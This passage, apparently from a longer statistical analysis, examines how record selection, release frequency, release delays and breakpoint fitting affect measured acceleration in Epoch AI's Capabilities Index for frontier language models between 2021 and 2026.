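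If a new record must beat the old one by at least 2 points, the number of records falls from 18 to 10. GPT-4's lead grows from 352 days to 426, because the first model to beat it by that margin is GPT-4o. Among the reasoning models, 8 of the 13 record-setters remain, and a line through them still climbs 14.2 points a year. In this period, marginal records increase the number of steps in the frontier but hardly affect its slope.

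### What happened to record scores later

If luck helped a model set a record, new test results should tend to lower its score. Epoch regularly refits the index, which allows a rough check.

Sometimes the changes alter which model holds the record. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Epoch had ranked it first with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. In the table used for the study of leading models, GPT-5.5 Pro had regained the lead, by 161.3 to 161.0. By September Claude Fable 5 led again, by 162.5 to 161.7. An analyst who fitted a line to record-setting models would have included Claude Fable 5 in June, dropped it a few weeks later and restored it in September.

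For a broader check, the table below compares the scores of reasoning models that had set records by December 2025 with their scores in September 2026. It leaves out GPT-5, whose score cannot change.

| Record-setter | December 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.43 | 136.64 | +0.21 |
| o1 | 142.28 | 142.67 | +0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | 144.03 | 144.63 | +0.60 |
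| o3 | 146.76 | 147.06 | +0.30 |
| o3-pro | 148.75 | 147.51 | −1.24 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.33 | 150.29 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 |

The record-setters' scores fell by 0.1 points on average. But a refit can move all scores up or down together, so the record-setters need a comparison group. The sixteen other models that scored at least 143 in December gained 0.27 points on average. Relative to them, the record-setters lost about 0.4 points, with a standard error of about the same size. The data are consistent with a small bias of the expected kind or with none.

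This test would probably miss part of any bias. Both tables draw on many of the same benchmark results, so a lucky result on an old benchmark raises a model's score in both. Other things also changed. In July 2026, for example, Bogaart and colleagues announced 13 more benchmarks in Epoch's collection, seven of which feed into the index. A cleaner test would score the record-setters and their closest rivals on entirely new tasks.

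The changes matter for individual steps. In the December table, o3-pro led o3 by 2.0 points, but in the September table it led by less than half a point. As a result, the rise from o3-pro to GPT-5 doubled from 1.25 points to 2.5. The effect is smaller over the whole stretch from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, where the pace fell from 14.8 points a year in the older table to 13.9 in the newer one. Most of that reduction comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which was the newest record-setter in December. The latest record is risky to rely on because there has been the least time to collect test results for it and, as the endpoint of the line, it strongly affects the slope.

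Selective reporting could add to the problem. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only favorable results, and it counters this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. If those results arrive later than the developer's, a new model's score would be too high at first.

Mistakes in the data can also create false records. The December table has a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated 24 May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The September table lists two versions, one from May with 127.2 and one from September with 132.7. The older data therefore includes a score close to the later version's four months too early. That score entered the running maximum just after April 2024, where Epoch's fit placed the acceleration. It kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet off the list of record-setters and stood for 111 days, until o1-mini came out. A similar mistake that made a score too low would probably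 not have changed the running maximum.

### Long gaps between records

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, and the models that followed it led for a median of about seven weeks. A line fitted only to record-setting models has no data points within those 352 days and four in the next 16 weeks. The long gap still lowers the slope, but the fit gives a year without progress less weight than a few months with frequent records.

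GPT-4's lead fills 352 rows of a daily maximum, but this doesn't always lower the slope. A line fitted directly to the five records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises 2.3 points a year. A line fitted to the daily maximum rises 1.4 points a year if the series ends on the day Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, and 2.6 if it continues to the day before o1-mini came out. The daily series includes the flat periods, but its slope depends on when the analyst ends it.

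In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI faced a similar problem when it compared how well different curves predicted later scores. For the series of releases, it averaged the prediction errors over days as well as over releases, so that periods with many releases would not dominate the comparison.

A line fitted through the record-setters also leaves out the time since the latest record. On 13 August 2026, the last release date in the September table, the trend for reasoning models was at 164.5 and the best score was 162.5. Claude Fable 5 had led for 65 days, longer than the median, and 20 more models had come out without beating it. Yet with the same scores, a line fitted in mid-August would have exactly the same slope as one fitted on the day Claude Fable 5 came out.

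A daily maximum includes the 65 days, but they lower its slope for the reasoning period only from 14.7 points a year to 14.6. The daily trend line is lower than the line through the record-setters because the daily series repeats each record score until the next one, while the record-setters' line uses it only on the day it was set. Relative to the daily trend, a best score of 162.5 in mid-August wasn't unusually low. If Claude Fable 5 had still been the leader at the end of 2026, the daily slope would have fallen to 13.0 points a year, while the slope through the record-setters would still have been 14.2.

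Forecasts based on record scores have a related flaw. On 13 August, Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next model on the reasoning frontier ran from 161.2 to 169.9. A model needed more than 162.5 points to reach the frontier, so the lowest part of that range was impossible. The method assumes that record scores scatter freely above and below a line, although each one has to exceed the last.

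A new record followed the gap in the summer of 2026 within a few months, so the flat summer was not the start of a slowdown. Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 is roughly 5 points above the trend extended to 3 December, which reaches 168.8, though the two numbers come from different fits of the index.

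## How more frequent releases change the measured pace

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, far longer than any other model in Epoch AI's July 2026 analysis. The next-longest leads were 98 days for o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The median lead after GPT-4 was about seven weeks.

Shorter leads don't necessarily mean faster progress. The pace is the average gain per record divided by the average time between records, so it stays the same if records come twice as often but are half as large. The scores and dates in Epoch AI's September 2026 table give both quantities:

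| Period | New records | Days between records | Points per record | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus (March 2023 to February 2024) | 1 | 352 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus to o1 (to December 2024) | 5 | 58 | 3.2 | 20.2 |
| o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro (to December 2025) | 7 | 51 | 1.8 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5 (to June 2026) | 4 | 45 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the newer jumps as faster but smaller. They are smaller than the jumps of 2024, which included two very large ones by o1-mini and o1, but the average size has hardly changed since that year. The time between records fell sharply in early 2024 and only slightly after that.

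The next lead was long. Claude Fable 5 took over on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 2 September, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026). If Fable 5.1 ended Fable 5's lead, that lead lasted 85 days. Fable 5.1 would then have led for one day, because OpenAI released the higher-scoring GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

### Which laboratories release more often

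Releases of all kinds have sped up much more than records. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship models from seven laboratories. On average, one came out every 38 days in 2023, every 29 in 2024, every 14 in 2025 and every 8 in 2026 (to mid-July).

Part of this change comes from new competitors. If seven laboratories each release a model every eight weeks, the industry averages one every eight days. But the two leading laboratories also sped up. In Segreto's data, Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same years.

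The numbers depend heavily on what counts as a release. Segreto counts models launched on the same day as one release and finds 24 in 2025. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report on ten laboratories, finds 84 in the same year. A third count is possible from Epoch AI's September table, by taking the separate days on which each laboratory released a model that has a score:

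| Laboratory | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 13 August | 2026 as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Google | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Meta | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Anthropic speeds up in this count too, but OpenAI's rate has barely changed since 2024. OpenAI was already releasing small models and revised versions that year, and this count includes them, unlike a count of flagships.

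SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) excludes point releases, which are small updates to an existing model. Under that rule, Anthropic and OpenAI sped up their releases, while Google, Meta and DeepSeek did not, apart from a burst of Google releases in the second quarter of 2026. Under Segreto's rule, Google shows nearly the opposite pattern, releasing models quickly in 2025 and at longer intervals in 2026.

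Both counts also miss Meta's Muse Spark. Segreto and SwiftAlerts report that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025. Epoch's table includes Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026 with a score of 152.6, and two updates from July and August. Meta went a year without a release, but by the summer of 2026 it was releasing models every few weeks.

For a frontier trend, the interval between records matters more than any of these counts, because a release that sets no record leaves the running maximum unchanged. Each additional release does, however, add another chance of a record occurring by luck. Keenable also tracked the interval between record-setting releases on a different index. The average over the latest five records fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026, while the total number of releases kept growing.

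### Why the intervals became shorter

Developers first pre-train a base model on a huge amount of text, then post-train it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Pre-training is the expensive stage. A laboratory can release something new much sooner by giving an existing base model more post-training, or by adding a cheap tier or a Pro version to a model family.

DeepSeek, which publishes more about its training than most developers, is an example of how much computing a developer can save by building on an existing model. According to figures Epoch AI collected, pre-training DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.66 million GPU-hours and the later stages took only 0.1 million. DeepSeek then turned V3 into a reasoning model, R1, with additional training that Epoch estimates at 18% of V3's total computing. V3, released on 26 December 2024, scored 133.1, and R1 scored 139.7 just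 25 days later, so an incremental release can bring a large improvement.

A model's name is also a poor guide to how much it improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as a new generation that came out of years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Lee puts it 4 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Epoch's index. Both models score 61 on the Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

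By contrast, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an upgrade to existing models, with faster output and a lower price. Fable 5.2 came 68 days after Fable 5.1. Its record score of 174 is ten points above the 164 that Lee gave Fable 5.1, although some of that difference may come from a refit of the index.

Segreto thinks competition drove laboratories to switch from saving up improvements for an annual flagship to releasing them as they are ready, because a laboratory that releases less often soon loses paying customers to its rivals. Segreto also points out that laboratories can make this switch only once. After that, even shorter intervals between releases would require something new, such as faster training or automated research.

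More frequent releases could also be a sign of real acceleration. SwiftAlerts set out to test a suggestion by the academic Ethan Mollick that laboratories whose AI helps to build its successors should release products faster. Anthropic and OpenAI fit this pattern, but SwiftAlerts notes that more money, better management or a decision to release more often would produce it too. Release dates alone can't show whether progress has accelerated, so it helps to work out how much a change in release frequency can alter the measured pace when the underlying progress is steady.

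### Steady progress with more frequent releases

Suppose a laboratory's underlying capability rises by 10 points a year. For two years the lab releases its best model every 12 months, and then switches to every 2 months. Each model comes out as soon as it is ready, and the tests measure its capability perfectly.

On release day, the best public model is as good as the best one in the laboratory. It then falls behind until the next release. With annual releases, the lag grows from zero to 12 months and averages 6 months, or 5 points. With releases every two months, it averages 1 month, or 0.8 points. Switching from annual releases to releases every two months therefore raises the daily maximum by 4.2 points on average, relative to underlying capability.

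| Year | Months between releases | Average underlying capability | Average daily maximum | Gain in the daily maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 105 | 100 | |
| 2 | 12 | 115 | 110 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 125 | 124.2 | 14.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 135 | 134.2 | 10 |

From year 2 to year 4, the daily maximum rises by 24.2 points, or 12.1 a year, which is 2.1 a year too fast. From year 4 onwards it rises by 10 points a year again, and the excess stays at 4.2 points.

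Release frequency can also distort a line fitted to each period separately. A daily maximum with only a few large steps produces a line that is too flat. If the period begins on a release day, ends just before another release and contains n equal steps, the fitted slope is

measured slope = true slope × (1 − 1/n²)

Two years of annual releases produce two steps and a slope of 7.5 points a year. Two years of releases every two months produce twelve steps and a slope of 9.9. The second slope is 1.3 times the first, although capability rose at the same rate throughout. With four years on each side of the switch, the ratio falls below 1.1. The bias is therefore mainly a problem for trends that cover short periods, as AI trends usually do.

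The intervals in this example are close to the real ones. During GPT-4's lead, the best public model had been out for an average of 176 days. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, the average was 32 days, with longer leads counting for more because they cover more days. At a steady 10 points a year, the difference between these averages corresponds to 4.0 points.

More frequent releases can explain only a small part of the faster pace of reasoning models. The frontier for these models rose by 25.8 points in 21 months, almost 15 points more than the roughly 11 it would have risen at the older pace of 6.4 points a year. Even if the average lag had fallen from GPT-4's 176 days to zero during that time, this would have added only about 3 points at the older pace. Most of the fall in the lag also happened too early to explain the difference, since the long gap between records ended in February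 2024, more than six months before the first reasoning models.

### Fitting the release dates

The lag does not appear if an analyst plots each record only on the day it was set. In the example, a model released at month 12 scores 110 and one released at month 26 scores 121.7, and both are on the true line. A line fitted to any selection of these data points rises 10 points a year. When progress is steady, more frequent releases add data points without making the line steeper.

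The Epoch AI analysis that dated the acceleration to April 2024 used release dates, so a shorter lag between releases can't have produced the measured acceleration.

But release dates create a different problem when the true trend isn't straight. An ordinary least-squares fit gives every point the same weight, so a year with six releases counts six times as much as a year with one. Suppose capability rises by 6 points a year for two years and then by 14 for two years, an average of 10. If releases are evenly spaced, a straight line fitted to them has a slope of 10. If the laboratory releases a model once a year in the first half and every two months in the second, the slope is 10.6, because most of the points come from the fast period. If the frequent releases come in the slow half instead, the slope is 9.4.

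The daily interpolated series, which Epoch AI used in its April 2026 report, solves both problems. Under steady progress, the straight lines between records lie on the true trend whether the records are two months apart or twelve, so a change in their frequency doesn't raise the measured pace. And because each day has one value, a month with many releases has no more influence than a month with few.

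The difference is visible in the two lists of record-setters that Epoch uses for older and reasoning models. These slopes come from the September table, with each series running from the first record on its list to the last:

| Series | Older models | Reasoning models | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setters at their release dates | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Daily maximum | 5.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
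| Daily interpolated | 5.7 | 13.9 | 2.4 |

The daily maximum makes the acceleration look largest because GPT-4's long lead flattens the older line, and shorter intervals between releases within the reasoning period steepen the newer one. The average lag in the reasoning period fell from about 40 days before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 24 days afterwards. At 14 points a year, this drop should make the daily maximum rise about 0.7 points a year too fast, which is close to the actual gap of 0.8 between the two daily series.

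Interpolation reduces the ratio from 2.8 to 2.4, so changes in release frequency account for some of the acceleration in the daily maximum. The pace still more than doubles after interpolation.

A weakness of interpolation is that it assumes steady progress between records. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024 and o1-mini scored 136.6 in September. The interpolated series spreads this rise evenly over the 84 days between them, or 29 points a year. If the improvement came from a sudden advance in August, the series starts to climb two months too early, and a test for a breakpoint may also date the change too early.

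### Releasing models sooner after training

After laboratories finish training a model, they test it, prepare the product and sometimes wait for a suitable moment to release it. This delay is separate from the interval between releases. A laboratory could release a model every month and still hold each one back for half a year.

If capability grows by g points a year, models come out d years after they are ready and the interval between releases is T years, the average shortfall below underlying capability is

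daily maximum: g × (d + T/2)

record-setters and daily interpolated series: g × d

The delay d appears in both lines, so interpolation can't remove its effect. If scores rise 10 points a year, cutting the delay from 6 months to 2 raises every later score by 3.3 points.

If a laboratory shortens the delay between finishing and releasing its models all at once, the change looks like a breakthrough. For example, a laboratory that releases a model every two months might cut the delay from six months to two. The first model under the new policy comes out two months after the last one under the old policy but includes six more months of progress. It scores 5 points higher than the previous model, compared with a normal gain of 1.7. After that, the gains return to their usual size.

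If the delay shrinks gradually over two years, the scores rise by 11.7 points a year during that time and then return to rising by 10 points a year. This looks much more like real acceleration, because the slope is steeper for as long as the delay keeps falling.

The delay can't fall below zero, which limits how much it can explain. The delay would have to shrink by 1.2 years every year to turn a true pace of 6.4 points a year into a measured pace of 14.2. Over the 21 months of the reasoning trend, that adds up to more than two years, so laboratories would have had to begin the period by releasing models that had been ready since 2022.

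Outsiders rarely know when a model was ready, but o3's dates give some indication. Epoch AI's data lists o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. OpenAI had therefore announced o3 three days after it released o1. The reasoning trend rises 4.5 points in 117 days.

Dating o3 from its announcement in December instead of its release in April lowers the measured pace from 14.2 points a year to 13.1, a surprisingly large change. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led for 16 days in the spring of 2025, would never have held the record, so the trend line is fitted to the remaining record-setters. This assumes that the model OpenAI announced was as capable as the one it released, which may not be true, and it treats o3 differently from every other model. Still, it shows that one long delay near the start of a trend can add a point a year to the measured pace.

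Most models in the same data were published and released on the same day, so announcements can't show whether release delays have generally become shorter. If delays have grown longer, perhaps because laboratories test more before release, the measured pace is too low. Models that a laboratory uses internally but never releases cause a related problem in Anthropic's own trend.

### Removing releases from the GPT-5 series

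OpenAI released seven models in the main GPT-5 line between August 2025 and July 2026. An analyst can test how release frequency affects the measured pace by recalculating the trend without some of them.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.6 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.3 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | +2.9 |
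| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.5 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.7 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161.1 | +2.4 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the score rises by 8.7 points in 259 days, or 12.2 points a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, it rises by 11.1 points in 336 days, or 12.0 a year. These rates use only the first and last scores, so the releases in between make no difference. Fitting a line to different selections gives more varied results:

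| Models included | Points per year |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.1 |
| All except GPT-5.1 | 12.3 |
| All seven | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.5 | 20.6 |

Including seven releases instead of four raises the measured pace from 12.1 to 13.6 points a year, but GPT-5.1 accounts for nearly all of the difference. It came early and scored slightly below its predecessor, which lowers the early end of the fitted line and makes it steeper. Without GPT-5.1, the remaining six models give almost the same slope as the original four. An analysis restricted to models that set a new record would exclude it.

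The 20.6 figure comes from only three models over 161 days, starting with the unusually low one. With so few models, the choice of which to include can affect the figure far more than how often they come out.

More frequent releases raise the average daily maximum for OpenAI's line, as in the steady example. With all seven releases, the daily maximum averages 154.0 over the 336 days before GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the maximum would have stayed at 150.0 throughout. The five releases in between raise the average by 4 points without changing either endpoint.

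This check can only remove releases from the record, so it assumes that GPT-5.6 Sol would have been just as good and come out on the same day if OpenAI had skipped the earlier versions. Frequent releases might have helped by bringing in revenue and user feedback, or they might have taken time researchers could have spent on the next model.

### Small steps and measurement error

Frequent releases make a frontier look smoother. If the frontier rises 10 points a year, annual releases produce steps of 10 points, and releases every two months produce steps of about 1.7. The annual releases look like a series of breakthroughs and the more frequent ones like continuous improvement, even if the research behind them was the same.

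The small steps are also harder to distinguish from measurement error. Scores for the leading models of mid-2026 have a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A model that is truly 1.7 points better than its predecessor would then have a 26% chance of scoring lower, or 18% if the two models share half of the error variance. For a true improvement of 10 points, the chance is practically zero.

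In the GPT-5 series, the score falls in one of the six steps between releases and changes by only 0.3 points in another. Neither is strong evidence about whether OpenAI's progress paused. Headlines about the latest record are often based on a difference this small.

The slope is easier to measure than the change from one release to the next, and more frequent releases make the estimate more precise. Over two years, annual releases provide three scores, including one at each end. If each score has an independent error of 1.8 points, the slope has a standard error of about 1.3 points a year. Releases every two months provide 13 scores and reduce the standard error to 0.8. The gain is smaller if the errors are correlated, and extra releases do not correct an error in the index's scale.

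## Testing for a change of pace in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has tested its index for a change of pace three times, first with data up to December 2025 and then in April and September 2026. All three found that progress at the frontier sped up in 2024, by a factor of between just under 2 and 3. The analyses used different starting dates, shapes of line and lists of models, which explain much of their disagreement about the size of the change.

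### A line with one bend

Epoch AI began its first test with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The running maximum reduced them to 17 record-setters, from DeepMind's Gopher to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch then fitted a line that can bend once:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is time in years and τ is the date of the bend. The slope is b before τ, where the last term is zero, and b + c after it. The last term grows from zero, so the two segments meet at τ.

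A program tried 5,000 dates for τ. It left out the earliest and latest tenth of the dates, where one segment would be fitted to only one or two models. For each date, it found the values of a, b and c that minimized the sum of squared errors, and it kept the date with the smallest sum. That date was 8 April 2024. The pace was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a slope ratio of 1.85.

A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one. Here it cuts the sum of squared errors (RSS) from 237 to 138. To judge whether that is enough, Epoch used two standard measures, AIC and BIC, which add a penalty for each of a model's k parameters:

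AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

The number of data points, n, is 17. Lower values are better.

| | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Line with one bend | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The fit with a bend scores better on both AIC and BIC. Epoch converts the AIC gap into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the bend, and the BIC gap into a Bayes factor of 5.7.

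Epoch also used the bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on random redraws of the data. In each redraw some data points appear twice and others not at all. Across 2,000 redraws of the record-setters, AIC preferred the bend 90% of the time and BIC about 80%. Redrawing the full set of models, and finding a new frontier each time, gave these 90% intervals:

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the bend | 6 points a year | 11 points a year |
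| Pace after the bend | 13 points a year | 18 points a year |
| Slope ratio | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

The data are therefore consistent with both a one-third increase in pace and a tripling. The date of the change is uncertain by 17 months, but even the latest plausible date is before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The acceleration may still have begun with those models, because the segments of the fitted line have to meet. If scores jumped suddenly, the line could reach the higher level only by starting to climb before the jump.

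### What 17 records can support

AIC penalizes complicated models too little when there is little data. The usual correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), which is 0.9 for the straight line and 3.3 for the bend. This cuts the bend's advantage from 5.2 to 2.7 and the evidence ratio from 13.5 to about 4.

The fit also gives all 17 scores the same weight, although some are much less certain than others. The 90% interval for Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and NVIDIA model from January 2022, runs from 94 to 127, while GPT-5 Pro's runs from 148 to 153. Epoch AI urged caution about scores from before 2023. The pace before the bend in April 2024 is the baseline for the comparison, but it depends on only six scores, which account for 111 of the 138 units of squared error. Gopher lies 5.9 points below the fitted line, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lie 6.4 and 5.3 points above it.

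The bootstraps don't fully capture this uncertainty. They change which models are in the sample but, as Epoch AI describes them, keep each model's score fixed. An error in GPT-4's score therefore appears in every redraw that includes GPT-4.

The record-setters are also not independent. GPT-5 Pro is a version of GPT-5, and o3-pro is a version of o3. Related models are likely to share strengths, weaknesses and errors in their scores, and each record has to beat the last. The 17 points therefore contain less information than 17 independent measurements would, but AIC, BIC and the bootstrap all treat them as independent.

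The misdated Gemini 1.5 Pro score matters less than its position suggests. Replacing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which should have held the record, moves the best bend to about 13 May 2024 and raises the slope ratio to 2.0.

### The effect of the starting point

In the same table, the frontier rose from 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or 17.0 points a year. How much faster that is than before depends on where "before" begins:

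| Starting model | Release date | Score | Points per year to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Later pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 109.0 | 15.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

Starting with GPT-4 instead of LLaMA-65B, which was released less than three weeks earlier, changes the result from almost no acceleration to a fivefold acceleration. LLaMA-65B is a poor choice because GPT-3.5, a much more capable model, had already been out for almost a year. LLaMA-65B appears to set a record only if the index leaves out all models from before 2023. Epoch AI avoided this problem in its September 2026 analysis by starting with GPT-4, which it considers the first true frontier model in the standard index.

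But GPT-4 was exceptionally good, which causes the opposite problem. It raises the start of the line, so progress after it looks slow and the next period looks fast by comparison. Suppose the frontier rises by a steady 10 points a year and a model comes out every six months. One model should score 110, but luck or an early breakthrough gives it 115. Later models return to the trend, scoring 115, 120 and so on. Measured from the exceptional model, the frontier gains 5 points in the first year and 10 in every later year, which looks like a doubling of the pace.

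If GPT-4 was that far ahead, the best available system did improve slowly in the year following its release and faster from then on. It would still be a mistake to treat that year's pace as normal for AI progress.

### A bend, a jump or a pause

The next table adds two shapes to the ones Epoch compared, both fitted to the same 17 scores. Each has a steady pace, interrupted by a single upward jump in one and a single pause in the other. Both have four parameters, like the bend, and use the date of the jump or pause that fits best. The last column extends each line to 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out with a score of 162.5.

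| Shape | Points per year | AIC | Forecast for 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.9 | 48.8 | 156.9 |
| Steady pace, jump of 7.3 points between o1-mini and o1 | 8.8 | 44.6 | 156.7 |
| Bend in April 2024 | 8.3, then 15.5 | 43.6 | 162.9 |
| Steady pace, pause between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 15.7 | 36.1 | 163.0 |

At the end of 2025, a trend with a single jump fit the scores almost as well as one with a lasting acceleration. Over the next six months, the trend with a lasting acceleration gave forecasts within half a point of the actual scores, while the single jump and a straight line both gave forecasts almost 6 points too low. Refits of the index have moved individual scores by about a point, which is too little to explain the difference.

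The pause fits best. Under this description, the frontier was already rising by about 15 points a year before GPT-4, then paused for a year and resumed at about the same speed. The forecasts can't distinguish a pause from a bend, because the two shapes are almost identical after 2024.

The case for a pause is weaker than its AIC suggests, because it depends on the first five scores, four of which come from models released within 97 days, and because the idea came from looking at the data. Still, the possibility of a pause shows how little is known about the earlier pace. The frontier clearly rose at about 15 points a year after early 2024, but whether that was unusually fast depends on a handful of uncertain scores from 2021 to 2023.

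### Eight curves and four metrics

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a much broader test. Instead of asking how well a curve fits known scores, it asked how well the curve predicts scores it hasn't seen. It used four metrics:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- a mathematics index, built from individual questions in several benchmarks
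- an index built from WeirdML, the coding benchmark

It prepared each metric in the four ways described earlier (record-setters, named releases, daily maximum and daily interpolated) and fitted eight curves to every version:

| Curve | How the pace behaves |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Has one constant value for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | Stays constant or changes once, whichever BIC prefers |
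| Log-augmented | Rises with the logarithm of time |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch limited the smooth curves to ones that accelerate, so the test mainly compares steady progress with different forms of acceleration. It is less suited to detecting a gradual slowdown.

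Epoch compared the curves for the ECI using expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far its forecasts were from all later scores. It then added one more data point, refitted the curves and repeated this until there were no more data points to add. Epoch measured errors over several periods, from the next data point to the next 12 months, but had decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over six months.

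For the two series made up of releases, Epoch averaged the errors both over releases and over days. Suppose four models come out in the first month of a six-month window and one in the last. An average over releases gives the first month 80% of the weight, so a curve can score well even if it is accurate only for the near future. Epoch needed only the average over days for the two daily series. The result is six rankings of the curves for each metric, or 24 in all.

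To see which rankings were close, Epoch ranked the curves again with small parts of the data removed. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves. Epoch describes this as an approximate check and not a formal statistical test.

The reasoning split, with a one-off jump and a steeper slope, performed best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Several accelerating curves also did well on each metric, so the test is stronger evidence for acceleration than for any particular shape or growth rate.

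WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that laboratories haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. But the data includes only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a real change of pace.

The agreement of the other three metrics is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because they score many of the same models and the mathematics index shares some benchmarks with the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that their version of the index accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. All three metrics also lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and training by trial and error works well. Epoch warns that progress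 may not have sped up as much in skills that are harder to check.

The reasoning split also had an advantage that validation can't remove, because Epoch knew by 2026 that reasoning models had been a turning point and chose the dividing line accordingly. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to include this curve among the eight.

### What agreement across the four series rules out

Epoch AI's broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data. More frequent releases can't be the main cause of the acceleration, because it also appears in the interpolated series. Pro versions and other minor variants can't be the main cause either, because the named releases exclude them. The result also doesn't depend on counting only record-setters, because the named releases include models that didn't set records.

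However, all four series follow leading models from leading laboratories, three of them come from the same list of records, and none is a pooled series. The frontier could have accelerated while the median scores in Epoch's September table rose nearly steadily.

The four series also share several possible sources of error. They use the same index, so any stretching of the scale affects them all. They start at about the same time, and GPT-4 is near the start of each. If GPT-4's score is several points too high, all four will show too much acceleration.

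### The September 2026 update

After adding four more months of releases, Epoch AI estimated a pace of 14 points a year for reasoning models, close to the first study's 15.5, and 6 for older models, well below the first study's 8.3.

The "before" period in the first study runs from December 2021 to April 2024 and includes the rise from Gopher's score of 104 to GPT-4's 126. In the September analysis, it runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so it excludes that rise but includes non-reasoning models released after the first reasoning models.

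In the September table, the frontier for non-reasoning models rose by 3.0 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 11.1 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5. A single slope of 6.4 points a year hides this change. From the summer of 2024, non-reasoning models were improving almost as fast as reasoning models later did, although eight months is a short period to judge by.

This makes it harder to credit the acceleration to reasoning alone. Epoch AI acknowledges that its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean, because laboratories made several changes within a few months. They used more computing power for each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and taught models to write out their reasoning. Some of these changes may have helped models that Epoch classes as non-reasoning. The year after GPT-4 could also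 have been unusually slow, in which case 11 points a year was a return to normal.

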